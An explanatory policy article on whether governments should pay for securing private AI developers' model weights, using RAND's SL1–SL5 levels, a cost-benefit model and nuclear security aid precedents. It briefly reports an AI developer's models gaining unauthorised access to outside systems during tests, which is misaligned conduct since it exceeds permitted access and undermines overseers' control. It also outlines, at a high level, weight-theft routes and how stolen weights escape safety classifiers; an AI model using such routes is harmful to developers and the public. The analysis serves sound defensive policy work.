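# State-funded model weight security for private AI developers

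## Private frontier models and the case for public security money

State-funded model weight security is the use of public money or state-provided services to protect the weights of AI models that private companies own. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Governments have paid before to protect dangerous things they did not own. The United States, for example, helped secure Russian nuclear sites, but the recipient there was a state. The most capable AI models belong mostly to companies with shareholders and competitors, so public money for their security also subsidises a business, and it may come from a foreign government. As of December 2026, there was no publicly known programme in which one government pays for weight security at another country's developers. The precedents come from other fields, and how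 far they apply depends largely on how much harm a theft would do, who would suffer it, and what the developer would do without help.

### What a thief gains

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through billions of weights, which training slowly adjusts until the output is useful. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By December 2026 the Greek news site newsit.gr, in *OpenAI και Anthropic*, put the investment behind the strongest models in the billions. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the architecture, which is how the weights fit together,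 but may be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

A thief who copies a model's weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, without the full set. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights and differ in the coverage of their classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who copied Fable 5's weights would not be bound by the classifiers and would therefore have Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. In September 2026, Anthropic described the successors to this pair as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of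 any model it had released.

Stolen access is a much smaller problem than stolen weights. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model over the internet. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access to the model. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

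### Who holds the weights

Public money for protecting model weights against theft makes sense only where the developer withholds the weights or has not yet released them. Some developers keep their weights on guarded servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them for anyone to download. Weights that are free to download cannot be stolen, so RAND sees no value in securing particular copies once a model is public. A company that runs a published model may still want to guard its own copy against tampering.

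The clearest examples of withheld frontier weights in 2026 are those of OpenAI and Anthropic, both private American companies. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported in August that Anthropic had a stronger internal model which it did not then plan to release externally. By contrast, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, has published weights. The blog ai.rud.is calls it as capable as Mythos 5, but this is the blogger's opinion and comes without test results. If it were right, the case for guarding Mythos 5 would be much weaker, since a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to risk an operation to steal it when it could download an equally capable model.

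AI developers vary in how much of their ownership and funding is private. Zhipu, which develops GLM, has taken investment from funds controlled by Chinese city governments, and the government of Abu Dhabi finances the Technology Innovation Institute, which developed the Falcon models. A government's spending on security at a developer it owns outright resembles a budget decision, but spending on security at OpenAI or Anthropic also benefits their outside shareholders.

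A private developer may also share custody of its weights with other companies. Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that its main commercial models were available directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that versions for American national security users ran in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. It listed the compromise of cloud infrastructure as one of six main kinds of attack on the weights. According to ai.rud.is' summary of the August report, Anthropic added that the exposure grows as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies in maturity. A developer might therefore have to spend part of a security grant at facilities it does not own.

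### The five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5, as the protection a system needs against that class. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has also put in place everything that SL1 and SL2 require.

| Level | Attackers the system can likely stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
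| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services, which can run more than 100 a year | Limits on output built into hardware, encryption of the weights even while chips use them |
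| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that of Top Secret material |

SL5 is defined more cautiously than the table suggests, as a system that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

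Weight security extends well beyond software. RAND identified 38 methods that a thief could use, including bribery, extortion, planting job candidates and armed break-in, and judged eight of them feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker. Many defences slow the thief down. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a developer can cap the rate at which data leaves the servers that hold them. At one megabyte per second, for example, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to get out, which gives the security team time to notice. The same cap can hinder engineers with good reasons to move data, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether such limits were worth the disruption to legitimate work.

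### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. It cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters summary carried by Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report independently, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. The summary does not identify the assessors or their methods. RAND had described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so "at or just below SL3" is an expert judgement, not a certification. The rating concerns how well the companies could resist an attack and, as the Greek business site newmoney pointed out, does not mean that a theft has taken place.

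Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes one source on the record, Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Rosen, who has studied both companies' security practices, says they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what protection against a state such as China requires.

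Anthropic's own documents make the claim believable in its case. Anthropic grades its protections on a separate scale of AI Safety Levels, and its ASL-3 is narrower in scope than SL3 despite the shared number. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 aims to protect weights against most non-state attackers. It excluded state attackers with novel methods and "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have persistent access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 explicitly covers insiders, so a developer that only meets ASL-3 falls short of SL3 on this point, which fits Rosen's "not even fully". The August risk report kept the exclusions, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic believed no frontier developer, including itself, met the bar for stopping such attackers.

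The evidence on OpenAI is thinner and consists mainly of the newspaper's sources and Rosen's judgement. newsit.gr reports that OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that model security was among its main priorities and that it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI. That answer is compatible with SL3, but also with much weaker security. Anthropic conceded that it needed to invest more against advanced state threats, and it called protecting the strongest models a matter of national security that requires public and private cooperation. A company that might receive public money has some interest in describing the problem that way, though the description may still be right.

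### Who pays, who hosts, who benefits

A public payment for weight security involves a donor (the state or international body that pays), a host government (the government of the country where the assisted firm or facility is located) and the firm. When a state pays a developer at home, it is both donor and host, so the same government sets the conditions, taxes the firm's profits and answers to the voters whose money it spent. It can also give the firm's staff security clearances and share secrets with them under its own law.

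When the donor is foreign, the donor, the firm and the host government have different interests. The donor wants to stop a theft that could hurt its own population. The firm wants the equipment but would rather not admit outsiders. The host government may welcome free security improvements at one of its most important companies, but it may also worry about what foreign testers learn, because thorough testing of a defence reveals how to get past it. In-kind assistance, meaning equipment, testing or training, adds to this worry because a team of testers would see much more of the firm's network than a donor that only sent money. Some host governments are themselves part of the threat, and could still have access to the weights after a foreign donor has paid for strong security. RAND warned that developers will have a much harder time securing their weights in countries whose intelligence services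 have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil.

### Why a developer may buy too little security

The standard economic argument for public money is that a developer bears only part of the damage from a theft, so it takes only that part into account. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes this argument in an essay on reaching SL5. It gives the example of a foreign adversary sabotaging a model with a backdoor for use in wartime, which would not change the developer's peacetime profits. IFP also argues that a developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not.

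A hypothetical example with made-up figures shows how the argument works. Developer D can buy a €100 million security upgrade that would cut the chance of somebody stealing its weights from 20% to 10%. A theft would cost D €600 million in lost business and everybody else €3,000 million, for example through cyberattacks that use the stolen model.

The upgrade lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points, so it saves D an expected 0.10 × €600 million = €60 million. D would have to pay €100 million for that, and declines. Society as a whole, D included, would save 0.10 × €3,600 million = €360 million, which is far more than the upgrade costs. In general, if *d* is the fall in the probability of theft, *F* the firm's own loss, *O* the loss to outsiders and *C* the cost of the upgrade, a case for public money exists when

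*d* × *F* < *C* < *d* × (*F* + *O*).

Some security upgrades cost more than they would save the firm but less than they would save society as a whole. These upgrades are worth having, but the firm will not buy them.

With a grant of *C* − *d* × *F*, or €40 million, D would break even on the upgrade. Any larger grant, on condition that D installs the upgrade, makes the purchase profitable. If the state instead pays the whole €100 million, the weights are no safer, and D receives about €60 million more than it needed. That extra money is transferred within society rather than lost. It goes from taxpayers to D's shareholders, or towards chips and salaries that D's competitors must fund themselves.

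Suppose a richer rival would lose €2,000 million in a theft. The same upgrade saves it an expected €200 million, so it buys the upgrade without help. A grant to this company therefore has no additionality, the economists' term for security that exists only because of the aid. The grant instead frees €100 million of the rival's own budget for other purposes, a problem known as fungibility. The state has in effect helped to pay for the rival's next model, although the state's accounts show spending on security. This is awkward for any government that wants to protect the most valuable weights, because the developers with the most to lose also have the strongest reasons to pay for protection themselves.

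Some grants to rich companies can still be useful. Spending rises steeply at higher levels of security, and so does the disruption to a developer's work. RAND expected SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and Rosen, in Gupta's account, said that isolated systems and tighter limits on employee access could slow model development. Suppose the upgrade also delays D's next product, at a cost to D of €70 million. The full cost is then €170 million, and D still saves only €60 million, so the smallest sufficient grant is €110 million. D would refuse the upgrade even if the state offered to pay the entire €100 million bill. The argument from competition matters most here, because part of the €70 million is business lost to rivals that did not slow down. That part would shrink if every developer had to meet the same requirement, which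 is one reason some former officials want mandates.

A foreign government will count mainly the harm that its grant averts at home. A grant of €40 million pays off for that government only if at least €400 million of the €3,000 million in outside damage would fall on its own population. For a full grant of €100 million, the threshold is €1,000 million, a third of the total. Other countries also benefit without paying, so each government has a reason to wait for another to act. The externality that keeps D from buying the security itself therefore also discourages possible donors.

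### The numbers that nobody has

In practice, a donor knows *C* fairly well, at least the part that suppliers charge for, but the other terms in the formula are hard to estimate.

There is no reliable record from which to estimate the chance of theft. RAND noted that most of the advanced groups that break into networks stay there for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. An absence of reported thefts from a developer is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. The chance of theft also changes over time. Developers are closing off easier ways of exploiting a model by checking customers more strictly and defending against distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one). According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August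 report concluded that theft of the weights becomes more attractive as these routes close. D's 20% chance could therefore be 30% a year later even if its defences had not changed.

It is even harder to estimate how much an upgrade lowers the chance of theft. The experts in RAND's study largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but their views on SL4 and SL5 diverged widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would already suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Either extreme undermines the case for a costly upgrade beyond SL3, because the upgrade would be either unnecessary or futile against the most capable attackers. A single gap can also defeat the upgrade, since a developer can harden all its other servers and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy on a weaker one. If the upgrade cut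 D's risk only from 20% to 18%, society would save €72 million, so neither a state nor D itself should pay €100 million for it.

The damage to outsiders depends on who the thief is, what the model can do, how soon a comparable model becomes free to download, and where the thief goes after failing to steal from D. If the thief turns to a rival with a similar model and weaker defences, the upgrade has protected D but done little for anyone else. The argument depends on the €3,000 million figure, which for these reasons is the least certain in the example.

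D, however, can estimate its own loss better than any government can, and it gains by understating it. If a theft would cost D €1,000 million or more, the upgrade pays for itself and the grant is wasted, but D has no reason to volunteer this. What the firm would have spent without help is just as hard to observe. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) with no grant in prospect, after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. But its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models, describes its security goals as public targets and "not hard commitments". A government that offered money in the autumn of 2026 could not have told which of these goals its money had affected.

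Additionality is easiest to establish when the firm cannot buy the help itself. According to Gupta, Rosen argued that the companies need access to classified threat assessments and specialised government expertise. No supplier sells classified threat assessments, so the firm could not have bought whatever protection they bring. A domestic donor can provide them once the firm's staff have clearances, but a foreign donor would have to share its secrets with a company that answers to another government.

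## US nuclear security aid to Russian state facilities

The best-known case of one government paying to secure dangerous weapons and materials in another country began as the Soviet Union fell apart. In November 1991, the US Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing, transporting and destroying Soviet weapons. The measure, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, grew into the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) programme. In 1995 the US Energy Department set up a second programme, Material Protection, Control and Accounting, to guard weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. Washington spent about $1.65 billion on these and related programmes around the world in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015).

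The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, added up the first decade of funding in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003). Congress had authorised $6.4 billion for threat reduction, and the Pentagon and the Energy Department had committed $1.8 billion of this to security at Russian sites. The Pentagon's share included $796 million for nuclear weapons sites. The Energy Department had committed $835 million to nuclear material and $159 million to the Russian Navy's warheads. Biological and chemical sites together received about 2% of the $1.8 billion.

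The work also outgrew its first budget. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reported in 2000 that the Energy Department had first expected to spend $400 million over seven years to secure 80 to 100 buildings in Russia and other newly independent states. Three years later, the department's list had reached 243 buildings in Russia alone. A donor may know what a fence or an alarm costs but not how many the recipient needs. With AI developers, the donor would not know how many servers and cloud regions hold a copy of the weights.

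### The sites and the upgrades

Russia kept its bomb-grade material at civilian research and fuel sites, at Navy stores of submarine fuel, and in the nuclear weapons complex, a network of ten cities that built and dismantled warheads. The weapons complex held most of the material, which totaled an estimated 600 metric tons. Terrorists could have built a bomb with as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which one or two people could carry.

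The Energy Department upgraded security in two phases. "Rapid" upgrades were simple measures, such as bricking up windows, fitting stronger doors, sealing containers and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled the material. "Comprehensive" upgrades added motion detectors, cameras, central alarm stations and computerised inventories. At warhead sites, the first phase cost about $1 million per site and the second about $10 million.

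RAND's SL3 resembles the two-person rule in requiring several people to approve access to the weights. Inventories are less useful for weights than for plutonium. A guard can detect missing plutonium by weighing its container, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original.

American specialists also designed the new systems to stop fairly modest attackers. GAO reported in 2001 that the systems were less strict than those in the United States and were meant to stop individual employees or a small group of criminals. These are roughly the attackers that SL3 covers on RAND's scale. Money for securing a frontier developer's weights would mostly have to go towards stopping foreign intelligence services, and the Russian programme offers little technical guidance on that.

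### What Russia signed

Before this work could start on a large scale, the two governments had to settle who could enter Russia, who would pay for accidents and who could inspect the results. They did so on 17 June 1992 in what became known as the umbrella agreement, reprinted as *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), where SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement". Separate implementing agreements covered particular jobs, and the umbrella agreement prevailed in any conflict with them.

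Under the agreement, Russia had to let American officials and contractors enter and leave the country, and to give the officials the same immunities as an embassy's technical staff. Russia could use the aid only for its stated purpose, and it needed written American permission before transferring any equipment, training or services to anyone other than an officer, employee or agent of either government. An ordinary private company would not qualify, so under these terms Russia could not have given one an American alarm system without Washington's permission.

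Russia gave up almost any right to sue over the aid, though it could still bring contract disputes and claims against Russian nationals. If an American contractor had started a fire while wiring a sensor, Russia could not have claimed for its burnt building or injured staff, and it would have been responsible for any claim from a neighbour whose property the fire reached. A 1992 implementing agreement on chemical weapons, circulated at the Conference on Disarmament, went further and freed the United States from responsibility if its equipment failed or the recipients misused it.

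The Americans and their contractors owed no Russian tax on the work. They could import whatever they needed without duties, licences or inspections, and could buy goods inside Russia tax-free. The exemption worked imperfectly, and in 2000 GAO examined how much programme money had gone on Russian taxes.

American representatives had the right to examine how the Russians used the aid and to inspect all related records. But they could examine its use at the sites themselves only "if possible", under procedures that the two sides had yet to agree on.

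The agreement ran for seven years, and either side could end it with 90 days' notice. Russia's promises on liability, tax, immunity and the use of the aid had no end date, but the right to inspect lasted only three years beyond the agreement. A donor that left, or that Russia asked to leave, would therefore still be protected from lawsuits after it could no longer inspect what it had paid for.

### Buildings the Americans could not enter

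GAO's 2003 review covered six groups of sites, and the results varied enormously.

| Russian sites | American access by early 2003 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and naval fuel sites | Generally good | Finished at 85 of 110 buildings |
| Nuclear weapons complex | None to 98 of 133 buildings | Finished at 14 of 133 buildings |
| Navy warhead sites | Sufficient | First upgrades at 33 of 36 sites |
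| Defence Ministry warhead stores | None, though the ministry signed an access agreement in February 2003 | About a third of the donated fencing installed |
| Biological research sites | Refused at many | Upgrades at 2 of 49 sites |
| Chemical weapons stores | Good at the two sites in the programme | First phase finished at 2 of 7 sites |

The Energy Department wanted to enter each building to see what it held, design a suitable security system, and check that the Russians had installed it and were using it properly. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy restricted access, citing national security and laws on state secrets. A new access agreement in September 2001 made little difference, because it dealt mainly with procedures such as who could visit and for how long. When GAO auditors asked to see two sites in July 2002, the ministry used the agreement to refuse them, saying their names were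 not on the list of approved visitors.

Both departments tried working at sites without having access to them. At Snezhinsk, a closed weapons city, the Energy Department spent about $1 million on upgrades to a building its staff had never entered. Its later rules would have forbidden this spending. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for warhead stores, and Russia's Defence Ministry agreed to install it at its own expense. Deliveries began in late 1997, but by spring 2002 the ministry reported that it had installed only 42 kilometres. The ministry was short of money for installation, and the Pentagon would not pay for it at sites it could not visit. The Pentagon estimated that installation would cost about $1 million per kilometre, or some $81 million for the remaining fencing.

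The lack of access also changed how the Energy Department spent the programme's money. Up to 2000, 72% of spending went to securing buildings. In 2001 and 2002 only 43% did, and the rest went to work such as maintaining equipment, guarding shipments and writing regulations. GAO accepted that this work was useful, but it did not protect the closed buildings.

Russia's willingness to cooperate probably explains some of both the access and the progress in the table, so the table does not show that access alone produced the progress. The Russian Navy had asked for help with its warheads, and Russia had fewer secrets to protect at civilian sites. Pentagon officials thought that access to the chemical sites was good because Russia had already declared its stockpile and international inspectors visited regularly. But they said that Russia's Health Ministry had closed five biological sites to them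 because taking part would have meant admitting that the sites had belonged to the Soviet weapons programme.

An AI developer could easily have both motives. It might let testers examine the servers that run its public models but not those that hold an unreleased model, whose theft would do more damage. It might also refuse help because customers would take it as a sign that the company's security was weak.

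The United States eventually made progress. By 2007 the Energy Department was reporting 175 buildings as "secured", according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, and US departments had together spent over $2.2 billion in Russia and other countries. But when GAO reported on 25 Russian sites in 2010, major facilities in three closed cities were still outside the programme.

### The agreement lapses

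Russia accepted the 1992 terms when it was poor. By 2012 it could afford to guard its own weapons, and its officials objected that the United States could inspect Russian sites while Russia had no similar access to American ones. Russia had objected to the liability terms for longer, and that dispute reportedly almost prevented the 2006 renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States proposed an extension in mid-2012 that kept most of the old provisions. Russia declined, and the agreement expired in June 2013.

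The two governments signed a replacement that month, under a 2003 treaty on nuclear clean-up in Russia. The White House's *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) presented it as building on the success of the old agreement, but the new agreement covered less. Work on the security of nuclear material continued, while Russia's Defence Ministry stopped taking part altogether. According to the U.S. State Department's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2013), Russia would now eliminate ballistic missiles, destroy chemical weapons and protect its warheads without American help.

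The near-total immunity from lawsuits also ended. According to Horner and Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*, Russia now had to notify the United States of a claim and could go to court if the two sides did not settle it within 90 days. The United States kept its tax exemption.

This smaller arrangement lasted until December 2014, when Russia ended nearly all cooperation in response to American sanctions over Ukraine. Congress also largely banned the Energy Department from funding new work in Russia. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) describes the work the Americans left unfinished. At one site, several kilometres of fencing, towers and sensors were only partly in place, and nobody from the United States could check whether the Russians had completed them. At another, Russia never signed the contracts for a $1 million guard building and a $300,000 software update. Some of the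 cameras from the early years were already obsolete.

People who had worked on the programme told GAO that it had significantly improved security. They had an incentive to rate their own work highly, and Russia refused to let GAO interview its officials, but site assessments also suggest that security improved. Between the ratings GAO reported in 2010 and those from about 2012 to 2014, the number of high scores for a site's ability to maintain its systems rose by about half, and the number of low scores fell by about half. In 2020, outside experts thought Russia had probably maintained its defences against intruders, but not those against theft by its own staff. A donor to an AI developer would similarly lose the ability to check on security if relations worsened, and the equipment it provided would become outdated sooner.

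### Who was paid and who was protected

The protected sites belonged to the Russian state, but much of the money never went to Russia. Under the umbrella agreement, each government awarded contracts by its own rules. Specialists from American national laboratories planned and carried out the Energy Department's upgrades, and the American companies Bechtel and SAIC were among the Pentagon's contractors at biological sites. Some work went to Russians. For example, the United States paid a Russian factory to refurbish railcars for warheads. The aid also protected Americans, since a stolen bomb might have gone off in the United States.

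Paying its own contractors lets a donor control quality, avoid giving the recipient cash and spend the money among its own voters. This was relatively harmless in Russia because Bechtel did not compete with Russian plutonium plants. An American donor securing an AI developer abroad might well hire Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which have the relevant expertise but also sell AI models, so the developer would have to show its defences to a competitor.

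### Whether the aid freed money for weapons

Critics of aid like this argue that it is fungible, because if the United States paid for Russia's fences, Russia could spend the money it saved on missiles. The usual reply is that the United States gave fences, alarms and training, which are hard to turn into missiles, and that the umbrella agreement banned other uses of the aid and let the United States inspect the records.

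This reply deals with diversion, where a recipient sells the equipment or uses it for something else. It does not fully answer the fungibility objection, because a recipient that had planned to buy the same equipment can accept the aid and spend its own money elsewhere. The aid adds security only to the extent that it exceeds what the recipient would have spent on that equipment. If the US paid for a $10 million upgrade on which Russia would have spent $3 million, the aid bought $7 million of extra protection and freed $3 million for other uses, including missiles.

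The case for in-kind aid therefore depends on *S* being small, and in the 1990s it probably was. A ministry that could not afford to install donated fencing was unlikely to have bought the fencing itself. The gift even required the ministry to spend some of its own money on installation, rather than freeing that money for other uses. As the Russian economy recovered, *S* must have grown, at least for the sites the government cared about most. A few of GAO's interviewees still worried in 2020 that site managers would cut security early in a downturn, because other work brought in revenue.

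In-kind aid answers the objection even less well for a company like Developer D's richer rival, which would have bought the whole upgrade anyway. Sending engineers and equipment frees as much of that company's budget as a cheque of equal value.

A related American worry was that better security would itself strengthen the Russian military. In January 2003 the US government ruled out most aid to sites that supported deployed warheads, although the Energy Department had already upgraded 24 such sites. GAO took no position on whether the worry was justified. The commercial version of this worry seems more plausible to me than the military one, since a developer could use state-funded security to win contracts from banks or defence ministries.

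### Aid on request through the IAEA

Donors can also pay through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which set up its Nuclear Security Fund in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Governments contribute voluntarily and can earmark their money for particular work. The agency uses the money to help states that ask, for example by sending experts to review how a country protects its nuclear material, training guards or supplying detection equipment.

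The state, which remains responsible for security on its own territory, has to request the IAEA review. The agency cannot send a team over a government's objections, and the company or institute that runs a site cannot invite one without its government. The weakness is that a government with badly guarded sites may never ask. But a recipient may find it easier to admit a mixed team from an international agency than one from a rival power, and a shared fund makes each donor less tempted to wait for someone else to pay.

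Even after the government's request, the experts would need the owner's permission to enter a privately owned site.

### What state ownership settled

The Russian government owned the sites, so by signing one agreement it could admit the Americans, waive its right to sue for damage to its buildings and forgo the tax. However, nine government bodies had a say over the biological sites, which badly slowed negotiations, and the Navy let the Americans in while another part of the military kept them out. These disputes were within one state, and its leaders had the authority to settle them.

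This condition fails most clearly for a private AI developer. If a foreign donor offered to secure D's weights, D's government could let the donor's engineers into the country and exempt their equipment from customs duties, but D would decide whether to let them into its network. If the engineers crashed a training run, D's shareholders would bear the loss, so the government would have to persuade D to give up its claim or promise to cover the damage itself. D and its government could each stop the project, for different reasons.

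The comparison with AI developers also fails on commercial competition. If a state paid for a frontier AI developer's security, the developer's rivals would lose out, but a plant that made warhead parts for the Russian army had no rivals to be disadvantaged by its free alarm system. There were small exceptions, such as sites that sold medical isotopes, and one expert told GAO that these were better able to pay for their own security.

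A government funding a domestic developer would avoid much of the difficulty over consent, because it could change its own tax and liability laws and make the security measures compulsory. It would still face the problem of competition.

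## Nuclear security money for private hospitals and medical isotope producers

The United States has also spent nuclear security money on private organisations at home. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, has paid for alarms and cameras at hospitals that hold radioactive material. It has also shared the cost of new plants with companies that make molybdenum-99, an isotope that doctors need for scans. Some hospitals turned down the free security, and molybdenum-99 became the subject of a long dispute about subsidised competition.

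### Free security for hospitals

Hospitals use sealed capsules of strongly radioactive material, called sources, to treat cancer and to irradiate donated blood so that its white cells can't harm the patient. Terrorists could combine a stolen source with explosives to make a dirty bomb, which would probably kill few people but could make part of a city unusable for a long time. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) cites estimates of $24 billion to $30 billion in damage from one such bomb. The hospital that lost the source would bear little of the damage, so it has the same reason as Developer D to buy too little security.

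The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required hospitals to secure their radioactive sources but largely let them choose how, and some secured them poorly. GAO visited 26 hospitals and medical facilities for a 2012 review. At one, someone had written the combination to the irradiator room on the door frame. At another, an official estimated that at least 500 people could reach the sources without an escort. The NRC also bases its security rules on deaths and injuries from radiation and leaves out economic damage, which would make up most of the harm.

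In 2008, NNSA began offering hospitals more protection than the NRC required, at no initial cost to them. Its contractors installed cameras, iris scanners and motion detectors, and fitted some machines with parts that make the radioactive source harder to remove. By March 2012, NNSA had spent $105 million on 321 of about 1,500 medical facilities, an average of about $318,000 each. It expected to reach the rest by 2025, at a total cost of $608 million.

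NNSA wanted every eligible facility to take part but could not serve them all at once, so it ranked them by risk. By March 2012, five states had received half the money, while Alabama, Michigan and Wisconsin had received none. This probably made little difference to competition between hospitals, but an AI developer could reasonably complain if it had to wait several years for help that its rival already had.

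### Why some owners refused

By July 2012, 14 facilities had declined the upgrades, four of them in large urban areas that NNSA considered high-risk. Managers at nine did not want NNSA's help. Three would not accept the full set of upgrades, and the other two either faced bankruptcy or planned to get rid of their sources.

One hospital told GAO that it was worried about the cost of maintaining the equipment. NNSA covered maintenance for three to five years, then expected a hospital to pay about $10,000 a year. That is little compared with the value of the equipment, but the hospital was short of money and its radiation safety officer thought the existing security was adequate.

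A blood bank wanted to put off joining the programme until it moved to a new building, which it planned to do within three years. Its irradiator held about 1,400 curies of radioactive caesium-137. An abandoned treatment machine with about the same amount killed four people and contaminated 85 houses in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987. The blood bank's officials agreed that their irradiator was vulnerable, and volunteered for the programme after GAO raised the matter with NNSA.

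These 14 were only about 4% of the facilities that had either received upgrades or refused them. Even a few refusals would undermine an AI programme, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a thief can choose the least protected. The measures could also slow developers' research, which would be a stronger reason to refuse than the cost of maintenance.

Acceptance did not guarantee lasting security either. Hospitals had to sign a statement that they would take over operating and maintaining the equipment, but NNSA officials said the statement was not legally binding. A funder of a private developer's security could put the same duty in a contract and demand its money back if the developer did not maintain the system.

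NNSA did not share its assessments of hospitals' weaknesses with the NRC or state inspectors, because it feared that hospitals would otherwise be less candid. A developer would probably ask for similar confidentiality, but then the regulator may not learn of a serious weakness at a company that rejects the help or lets it lapse.

Accepting help can also expose the owner to new risks. In May 2019 an NNSA subcontractor accidentally broke open a caesium source at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. The University of Washington closed the building until April 2021, and NNSA estimated the total cost at $156 million, nearly 500 times the cost of an average hospital security upgrade. Russia had waived claims for this kind of damage, but a private developer probably would not do so.

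### Replacing caesium irradiators

NNSA has also tried to reduce the number of radioactive sources that need guarding. X-ray machines can do the work of caesium irradiators without radioactive material. Since 2014, NNSA's *Cesium Irradiator Replacement Project* has offered to remove old irradiators for free, which saves each owner at least $500,000. It also pays up to half the price of an X-ray machine, but only after the owner has given up the old device and installed the new one. A 2018 law set the goal of eliminating caesium blood irradiators in the United States by the end of 2027, though owners can still decline to replace theirs.

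According to NNSA's Office of Radiological Security, by July 2025 the agency had removed, or had contracts to remove, 75% of the country's self-shielded caesium irradiators, the type the project targets. In April 2026, ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA removes all cesium-137 irradiators from 13th state* reported that South Carolina had become the 13th state or territory without any.

Many of the sources removed for free would probably have stayed with their owners without the offer. GAO's *High-Risk Radioactive Material* (2023) found that the cost and difficulty of disposal were among the reasons owners kept sources they no longer used. It also makes sense for owners to pay half the price of a new machine, because they get a modern device, less risk of liability and lighter security rules. A donor could similarly ask an AI developer to pay for the part of an upgrade that benefits the developer's business.

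Removing the hazard is harder with AI. A developer can delete old copies of its weights almost for free, but it needs at least one copy to run the model. AI has no equivalent of the X-ray machine that would let a developer sell the same service without holding anything worth stealing.

### Medical scans and weapons-usable uranium

Molybdenum-99 decays into technetium-99m, which doctors inject into patients to produce images of organs and bones. Around 80% of nuclear medicine procedures, or 30 to 40 million examinations a year, use technetium-99m, according to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2017).

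Most producers make molybdenum-99 by irradiating pieces of uranium in a research reactor. A processing company extracts the molybdenum and sells it to manufacturers of generators, small devices from which hospitals draw technetium as they need it. The supply has to be continuous because molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 66 hours, so about a sixth of a batch is left after a week.

For decades, medical isotope producers mostly used highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a nuclear weapon. Switching them to low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb, would reduce the amount of weapons-usable material in civilian trade. The United States had a second reason to act because it relied on imported isotopes, and long shutdowns of a Canadian and a Dutch reactor in 2009 and 2010 caused a worldwide shortage.

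The American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012 addressed both problems. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Act set up a programme to share the cost of domestic production without highly enriched uranium, whatever technology a company used. It also phased out American exports of highly enriched uranium for making medical isotopes, so foreign producers that relied on those exports had to convert or find another supplier. NNSA helped foreign producers convert, and the large ones in Belgium, the Netherlands and South Africa have since done so.

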